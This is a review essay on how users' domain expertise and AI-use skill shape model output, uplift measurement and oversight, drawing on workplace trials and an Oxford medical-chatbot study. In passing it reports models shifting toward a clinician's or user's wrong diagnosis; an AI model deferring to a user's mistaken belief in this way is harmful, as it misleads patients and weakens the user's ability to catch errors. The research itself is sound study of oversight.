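# How user expertise affects what AI systems can be made to do and how well people check their work

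## How a user's knowledge enters the result

Two people who give the same task to the same large language model can get very different results, partly because they know different amounts about the subject and partly because one is better at using the system. These differences affect both the quality of the model's output and the user's chance of noticing when it is wrong. This matters to developers and governments, whose tests of what a model can do often rely on skilled people to get its best work, and to anyone who relies on a person to catch a model's mistakes.

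In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company try to build a system that predicts which employees will leave. Each had 30 minutes for this data-science task and used the same agent (a model that carries out work in many steps, such as writing and running programs), which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants were told that the dataset held no record of who had actually left, so they had to construct a stand-in for it. A senior designer with little background in data science sent the agent two messages. He pasted in the whole brief and asked for a plan, then asked whether the result met the requirements. His notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) scored 100% for completeness, but he scored zero on questions about what he had built. Another participant, a data scientist,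 completed 12.5% of the notebook and scored 100% for understanding.

Whether the designer or the data scientist got more out of the agent depends on what one counts. The designer's finished notebook contained label leakage, because the agent had made up the missing outcome from the same variables that it then used to predict it. This kind of error makes a model's accuracy look excellent when the figure is meaningless. Eleven of the 15 notebooks with a trained model had this error, and none of the participants who made them noticed, including four whom the researchers classed as experts. The data scientist was one of only two participants who saw the problem or deliberately avoided it. The study can't settle much, since its 20 participants all came from one company and rated their own expertise, but the example illustrates most of the points that follow.

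### Two kinds of skill

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the task, such as virology, accounting or data science. A novice has little of that knowledge but may well be an expert in something else, as the designer was. AI-use skill is skill at prompting, steering and questioning an AI system, whatever the subject. It includes knowing basic things about what the system can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example that people in laboratory studies may not realise they can upload photographs of their experiments to a chatbot.

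Skill at solving problems alone only partly predicts skill at solving them with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older models. They estimated each person's ability in both settings and found a correlation of 0.34. It rose to 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, for whom the estimate of solo ability is firmer. Perspective-taking, the degree to which people's messages allowed for what the model could and could not know, predicted the quality of the model's replies, while solo ability did not. This finding calls for some caution because language models scored perspective-taking from those same messages, and a clear, well-specified request might get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking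 about the model's point of view.

### What the model produces

Elicitation is everything people do to get the best performance from a model, including prompting, follow-up questions, tools and further training. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the aim as bringing out a model's full capabilities. Elicited capability is the performance that a given user or tester obtains. Standalone performance is the model's score when it receives the whole task directly, without a human user. Neither is necessarily the most the model can do. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn new capabilities out of a model long after its release.

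In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra with prompts written to imitate three users with different kinds of knowledge. In each of 40 tasks, the model had to get a checking program to accept a mathematical claim over several rounds of exchange. It passed 9 tasks with no guidance. It passed 14 with an "engineer's" working tips, such as keeping a record of the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission. With a "student's" general directions it still passed 9, although more attempts took broadly the right approach before failing in the execution. It passed 22 with an "expert's" strategy for the particular problem.

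The engineer's tips resemble AI-use skill and the expert's strategy resembles domain expertise, so both kinds of skill improved the output, while a little subject knowledge did not raise the pass rate. The figure of 22 is probably too high, because the expert prompt also described how the researchers had constructed the problem, which an expert would seldom know about a real-world problem.

A user's expertise can also affect the result through vocabulary alone, without any strategy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 small medical and general models on the same case facts in different wordings. Mean accuracy was 63.5% with a clinician's wording and 54.6% and 53.1% with two versions of a patient's. A stated role changes the reply too. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health advice, found that models answering questions about medication recommended consulting a professional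 in 99.6% of replies to patients and 57.7% of replies to clinicians. This difference may be sensible, but it means that a tester who poses as a clinician is not measuring what a patient will get.

### What the user does with it

Once the model answers, the user has to decide what to do with the answer. Oversight means checking an AI system's work and correcting, rejecting or stopping it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Psychologists have long studied over-reliance among pilots and machine operators, and they distinguish automation bias (favouring an automated system's suggestion over other evidence) from automation complacency (too little monitoring of a system that has usually worked).

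Skill at using AI also matters at this stage. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sorted some 27,000 ChatGPT conversations by how skilfully the user used the system. After setting aside two unusual batches, they found failures in 64% of the conversations of the most fluent users and 24% of those of the least fluent. Fluent users attempted harder tasks, which may explain part of that difference. Among the least fluent users, 86% of failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation appeared to end well although the answer did not meet the user's needs, compared with 22% among the most fluent. Some of this pattern follows from the definitions, because pushing back both counts as a sign of fluency and makes a failure visible. Another limitation is that language models assigned all the labels.

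Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than comparable people do without it, so it covers both stages. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute has used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. Only RAND's usage allows a comparison between kinds of user on ordinary work.

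### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how the two stages combine. It is purely an illustration, devised for this purpose, and its numbers come from no study. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and let

- p be the chance that the model gives this user a right answer,
- h the chance that the user accepts a right answer,
- c the chance that the user rejects a wrong one,
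- s the chance that the user, having rejected an answer, finds the right one alone.

The user can then end up right by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and recovering it alone, or by rejecting a wrong answer and replacing it:

accuracy = p·h + p·(1−h)·s + (1−p)·c·s

The share of cases in which the user accepts a wrong answer is (1−p)·(1−c). Here are three users.

| User | p | h | c | s | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
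|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 3% of cases |
| Hesitant novice | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 28% of cases |
| Novice who accepts everything | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | any | 0.65 | 35% of cases |

A hesitant novice rejects 40% of the model's right answers, can seldom replace them, and still accepts most of the wrong ones. Accepting every answer therefore raises the novice's accuracy by 19 percentage points, but it also ends oversight, because the novice no longer rejects any of the model's errors.

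When does a user's own judgement beat deference? A little algebra gives the condition:

(1−p)·c·s > p·(1−h)·(1−s)

The left side is the wrong answers that the user catches and repairs, and the right side is the good answers that the user discards and fails to recover. For the hesitant novice, the two sides are 0.014 and 0.208. For the expert, they are 0.042 and 0.018, so the expert's judgement adds only 2.4 points to the 90% that the expert would have scored by accepting everything. This margin shrinks as models improve. If the expert's other three numbers stay the same, the expert too would score higher by accepting everything once p passes about 0.955.

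This doesn't justify giving up on checking, because accuracy is the wrong measure of an overseer. If the novice could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the expert (h = 0.95, c = 0.7) but s stayed at 0.2, accuracy would be 0.67, hardly better than deference. Yet the share of cases in which the novice accepts a wrong answer would fall from 35% to about 10%. If the novice can stop the work or hand it to someone more competent, that is a large gain in safety that accuracy barely reflects.

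The real values of h and c are hard to measure. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the usual experiment comes from older research on how people take human advice. In its common form, a person answers alone, sees the AI system's answer, then answers again. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice. Advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. That rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

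Neither rate can be used directly in the table. The 1.7% excludes people who were already wrong and accepted a wrong answer, whereas 1−c includes them. Researchers differ on whether to count these people. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten treated any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and another ten counted only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the advice.

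The calculation also ignores follow-up questions, though a user may succeed on a second attempt with the model's help even when s, the chance of succeeding alone, is low. It counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong film title. It treats every answer as right or wrong, but much work can't be judged that way, as the designer's notebook shows. Finally, it uses the same value of s whether the user rejected a right answer or a wrong one. That is doubtful, because someone who has just dismissed the right answer is poorly placed to find it again.

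A more serious omission is that the user's errors and the model's errors are not independent. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without a simulated clinician's reasoning. An expert's reasoning raised the share of replies that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, though some of that gain came from models repeating the answer from the expert's own list. Reasoning from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis cut the share by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. So p can fall in the same cases that the user has misjudged, and c would probably fall there too, because the wrong reply agrees with what the user already believes.

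A user's wrong suggestion can mislead a model more when the user is an expert. Across the seven models in *ROUNDS* (2026), final accuracy on one set of cases was 61.0% after a layperson suggested a wrong diagnosis and 34.1% after a clinician suggested the same one. A stricter control with GPT-5-mini, which changed only the description of the source, found a smaller gap, with 71.8% accuracy for the layperson and 64.9% for the clinician.

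### The comparison that a complete study needs

To separate these effects, a study needs to test novices and experts, each with and without AI, and the model alone. The four human groups show how much AI helps each kind of user, and hence whether it narrows or widens the gap between them. Comparing assisted novices with the model alone shows how much of the model's performance is lost when a novice uses it. An Oxford trial found such a loss when members of the public consulted chatbots about medical symptoms. Comparing assisted experts with the model alone shows whether the expert still contributes anything.

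Most studies lack at least one of these groups. Experts are usually the ones missing, presumably because they are expensive. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large laboratory trial, had only novices. The paper suggests that effective use may take more prompting expertise than the participants had, but testing that idea would require a group that has the expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer. It compared novices with and without a model, models alone, and experts who had the internet but no model. It did not include experts with AI, so it cannot show whether they would have gained as much as the novices did.

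*Bridging the experience gap* compared junior anaesthetists, with and without AI, to seniors who worked without it. Working alone, the juniors scored 61.7 for accuracy. With AI they scored 86.0, close to the seniors' 91.7. Because the seniors didn't use AI, the results don't show how much of the difference between the groups would remain if both used it.

Some studies do include all four human groups. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned people within each group to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared junior, senior and expert doctors treating stroke, with and without AI support, and also scored models alone. Support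 raised the accuracy of treatment decisions from 73.1% to 88.6% overall, and from 60.0% to 84.6% among junior doctors who were not stroke specialists. However, only 12 doctors took part, two of them in the expert group. They were given the model's recommendations and didn't write prompts, so their results bear on h, c and s but don't show how a doctor's expertise would have affected p.

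## Workplace experiments in which beginners or experts gained more

Economists and management researchers have compared more and less skilled workers, with and without AI, on a far larger scale than the trials with doctors, and have reached opposite conclusions about who gains. Most of their results fit a pattern in which AI narrows the gap in output when the model can do most of the task well, but the gap tends to stay or widen when the user has to supply knowledge that the model lacks. Much of this research used models from before 2025, so its effect sizes are out of date.

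### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's results with that of colleagues without the tool. Managers chose the order, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

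Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the tool. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Newcomers also gained more than experienced workers of similar skill. Workers with the tool and two months in the job did as well as workers without the tool who had been there for more than six months.

The researchers attribute this to the tool spreading the best workers' practices. Its developer trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome, with extra weight given to those of top performers. The model could therefore learn things that good workers may not be able to put into words, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. Its suggestions give beginners new ideas but mostly repeat what top performers already do.

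Several findings fit this account. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, against 10% for those who followed them least. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. Stronger evidence comes from software outages. After a few months of use, workers handled chats faster than before even when the tool was down, but only if they had followed its advice closely, which suggests they had learned from it. Still, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Nobody compared the tool with a version trained without the extra weight on top performers, so the mechanism is plausible and partly supported, but the study didn't isolate it.

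The best workers' resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, yet they followed the suggestions more often over time. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline among the best workers in a randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In early 2024 the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. The tool raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of workers with the lowest previous ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often with the same problem.

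Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad scores to be less extreme the next time. People selected for very low ratings would probably improve a little without help, yet the estimated effect for the bottom fifth is about as large as the entire before-and-after rise among those who had the tool, from 2.18 to 2.98.

Ni and colleagues also examined why the top group got worse. These workers didn't appear to receive poorer suggestions, and they used the tool in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% in the bottom group. But when they used it, they juggled conversations differently, spending longer away from each customer and taking 9% longer to reply. This suggests that disrupted routines, more than blind trust, explain the decline. Even the top group was fairly new to the work, however, as everyone in the experiment had been in the job for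 less than a year.

### Consultants and general business tasks

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Organization Science*) reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It was published in 2026 but used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. The jagged frontier is the uneven line between what a model can and can't do, and two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

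About half the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop a new shoe and plan its launch. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 did them well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers roughly a third higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports an improvement of 31% for consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task, done without AI, and 11% for those in the top half. Because these figures compare each group's later work with its score on that first task, regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference between the halves.

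The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.08), but it doesn't support the idea that a little training in AI use protects people from a model's errors. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even when they were wrong, which could make it harder for a manager to spot a mistake from the finished report.

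So AI helped consultants at the same firm with one kind of task and hurt them on another. It is less clear whom AI hurt most. Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case, but this figure combines people with and without AI.

A newer experiment found that AI greatly narrowed the gap between people with different amounts of schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Roughly half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

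Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). With AI, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.139. Both groups improved substantially, by 0.834 standard deviations for the more educated and 1.242 for the less educated. But the task required no specialist knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about domain expertise.

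The two groups differed more in understanding than their emails suggested. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it. This test did not measure whether months of use would erode people's skills.

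### Experienced programmers

The clearest evidence that AI can hold experts back comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

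The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, as one would expect if AI has least to offer people with deep knowledge of a project. Becker and colleagues treat this last result as only suggestive, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

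METR's trial and the customer-support study barely conflict, though people often contrast them. In both, the most experienced workers gained little or did worse with AI. METR's trial had no beginners, so it doesn't show whether they would have gained more.

METR (2026) found signs of a speed-up in a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR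 thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, since the missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests the programmers could pick out the tasks where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. It also supports METR's worry, since they were most likely to withhold these tasks.

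Surveys asking people how much AI helps them are easier to run than experiments but less trustworthy. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Where some prior knowledge was needed

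Two newer studies found advantages for people who already knew the work. The larger one involved nearly 6,000 shoppers who pick groceries for Instacart, an American delivery company. Researchers gave some of them an AI tool that showed where to find products in the shop. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a summary by the association that published the study, reports that guided shoppers were 3.29% faster and had 3.83% lower refund rates on average. Inexperienced shoppers relied on the tool more but didn't consistently do better. Experienced ones were better at combining its advice with their own judgement, especially on complicated trips. The summary gives no figures for the size of this advantage. Finding products in a shop is also very different from writing or programming with a language model.

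An experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology firm, was much smaller but closer to ordinary office work. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), 78 employees had to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Some were professional writers, some were marketing specialists who understood what the writers did, and the rest were programmers and data scientists with no background in writing or marketing. Executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

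AI almost removed the differences between the three groups' plans. Writers averaged 3.82 without AI and 4.12 with it, marketers 3.04 and 4.18, and technologists 3.02 and 4.05. For the articles, writers with AI averaged 3.96 and marketers with AI 3.92, but technologists averaged 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Many of the technologists had pasted in the model's text. With 78 people split among three jobs, each with and without AI, each average comes from only a handful of people, so the difference between 3.96 and 3.92 is not meaningful. The contrast between the technologists' two tasks is much larger, since AI raised their plan scores by about a point but did not improve their article scores.

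### Why the results differ

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, helps to sort out the explanations. Suppose that a person's final score is a blend of what they would score alone (b) and what the model would score alone (m), with weight d on the model:

aided score = (1−d)·b + d·m

gain = d·(m−b)

If a beginner and an expert rely on the model equally, the beginner gains more because the beginner's b is lower. An expert who is better than the model loses. The gap between the two shrinks to (1−d) times its former size, so the result in Argentina corresponds to a d of about 0.75. AI can therefore narrow the gap without teaching anyone anything, because everyone relies on the same source. The gap can widen only if people use the model differently, for instance if experts rely on it only where it is better than they are.

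The explanation with the best experimental support is how hard the task is for the model. The consultants' experiment randomly assigned similar people to two kinds of work, and on average AI improved results in one and worsened them in the other. However, the kind where AI did harm included only one task, and the two kinds of work also differed in other ways. The IG Group results are consistent with this explanation. If the technologists mostly pasted in what the model wrote, their score of 3.38 is a rough guide to the quality of its articles, and its plans must have been considerably better. This is an inference, because the reported scores don't include one for the model working alone. In customer support, the tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, at 14%, compared with about 10% on the most common ones. Workers knew less about the rarer problems, but the tool still had enough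 examples to learn from.

The most popular explanation for experts' advantages is their judgement, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a study that INFORMS summarises in *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), Caplin and colleagues asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. They measured each person's ability and calibration (how closely their confidence matched their accuracy). AI raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points on average, by nearly 10 among low-ability people who were well calibrated, and by the least among skilled people who were poorly calibrated.

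AI reduced the gap between the best and worst performers by 34%. In a simulation in which everyone was perfectly calibrated, the reduction was 61%. The people who needed AI most tended to be the worst calibrated. People who know when they are likely to be wrong probably also know when to take advice. But the researchers didn't randomly improve anyone's calibration, so some other trait of well-calibrated people could explain part of their advantage.

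Skill with AI may matter independently of knowledge. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students taught themselves about language models, with or without ChatGPT. Skill at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted who gained from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Again, the skill was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference in gains.

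At Alibaba, by contrast, better workers used fewer of the tool's suggestions but were hardly better at telling good ones from bad. The top fifth of workers used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the final category of the customer's problem and 15.5% of those that didn't, while the bottom fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%.

A ceiling effect, in which experts gain little because they already score near the maximum, can't fully explain their smaller gains. The top half of the consultants still improved, and in Argentina the scores of people with AI remained widely spread instead of bunching at the maximum. A ceiling also can't explain why some skilled workers got worse, as the programmers and the best customer-service workers did.

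Short deadlines might favour beginners, who can paste in an answer while experts have no time to improve on it, but none of the workplace experiments varied the deadline to test this. Anand and Idan randomly required some students to study for four hours a day instead of three. However, all the students they compared were novices using ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether extra time changes the gap between novices and experts.

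The age of the model affects how much people gain. METR's two trials suggest this, but the mix of participants, the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task, which was to speed up a program for training a model. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

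No experiment has yet given beginners and experts older and newer models on the same task to test whether better models narrow or widen the gap between users. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise at one stage of AI progress and fall at another. The blend above gives a reason to expect the gap to narrow in the long run, because once the AI model is better than the experts at the whole task, they too do best by relying on it. But that holds only for tasks that the AI model can do from start to finish.

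## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

By 2024, language models could usually name a likely illness from a full written description. But a person with a bad headache has to write that description themselves, which means working out which details matter, and then decide what to do about the reply. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people asking ChatGPT about health every day, so even a low rate of mistakes at these steps would affect many people.

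*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford and found that they were large. Chatbot users did no better than people using their ordinary sources of information, and in one respect did worse.

### How the Oxford trial worked

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined that the symptoms were their own. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The illnesses in the others included a common cold, gallstones and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Every scenario also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

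Participants then said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered in making that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

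Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best choice of care. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Only an exact match counted as correct, so choosing an ambulance when the right answer was accident and emergency scored the same as choosing self-care.

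Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers pooled their lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the pooled list, even if it also named wrong ones.

### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. They added this test after registering their plan for the trial, to help them understand the results. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They did so less often in conversation with users, and the users' final answers included one even less often.

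| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User's final answer contained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the user's answer.

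Users' incomplete descriptions explain much of the drop in the quality of the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to the diagnosis.

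Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as an example of the model's inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of the condition in the scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). A doctor would have known to mention it. The symptoms in the first message were still worrying enough that the model should have asked more questions or recommended urgent care.

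Other errors had less to do with the user's knowledge. In two conversations the model focused its response on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second drop happened because users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the list. That share would have risen much more if users had been good at choosing among the suggestions. Two users seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them remarked that it had seemed confident. Users had to separate good suggestions from bad ones, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a single piece of advice, as people do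 in a typical reliance experiment.

The scoring probably exaggerates both losses. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a user who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69% without using any judgement, while a user who narrowed the list to one condition lost that advantage. This also favours a model that answers the full scenario with a long list.

### Naming the illness and choosing what to do

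The control group was better at naming conditions than the chatbot groups, scoring 47% against at most 34.5%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* It was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing the right care. About 43% of these answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

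On this second question, the models working alone chose the right care in only 56.3% of cases, so their users' accuracy could not fall as far below theirs. Llama 3 alone chose correctly in 48.8% of cases, which was not significantly better than the people who used it.

It isn't clear why people with ordinary sources were better at naming conditions. The scenarios described common illnesses that many people might recognise, and the researchers note that results could differ for rare ones. Some chatbot users may also have dropped a good first guess after the chatbot suggested something wrong. The trial can't test this, because participants did not record a guess before they consulted anything.

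In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The results support the narrower conclusion that chatbots made people worse at naming what might be wrong but not measurably worse at deciding where to go for help. Even so, most people in every group chose the wrong care. Users' impressions were also unreliable, since people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

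### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on exam questions or on conversations with simulated users. Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted their results.

The researchers collected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model's exam score was higher than the score of people using that model on the matching scenario. Sometimes the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. Exam scores were largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard. The weak relationship may be partly due to noise, because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered subarachnoid haemorrhage. But exam questions supply the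 relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so they can't test whether a patient would have mentioned those facts or recognised the right answer among several suggestions.

To simulate patients, the researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult one of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved far more alike than the real participants did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did.

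The simulations were not much use for identifying which scenarios real people would find difficult either. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care, real people did only about 2 or 3 points better, and that estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between how simulated patients and real people did.

One likely reason is that telling a model to act as though it knows no medicine doesn't remove what it has learned about which symptoms matter. Research on customer service suggests another: according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers tend to give all the relevant information at the start and to cooperate patiently when the AI agent makes mistakes. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the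 Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences when it compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with complementary weaknesses was a first step towards closing the gap.

These findings are a reason to be cautious about any experiment that uses prompts to imitate people with different levels of knowledge. Shu and colleagues imitated an engineer, a student and an expert this way, and real people with the same knowledge might have got less out of the model.

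### How far the result extends

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that it was somewhat misleading to describe the models as performing well "alone", because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. She has a point, since doctors wrote the scenarios that the models were given. The scenarios were plainly worded and contained irrelevant details, but the doctors had made sure that the important facts were there. The 94.9% figure therefore measures a model's performance when a doctor has selected the facts. This makes the trial more informative about expertise, because much of what the participants lacked was the ability to select those facts themselves.

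*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the well-formed case that a model gets in a typical test. Doctors normally close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. On this view, a chatbot for patients needs to be good at both interviewing and diagnosis.

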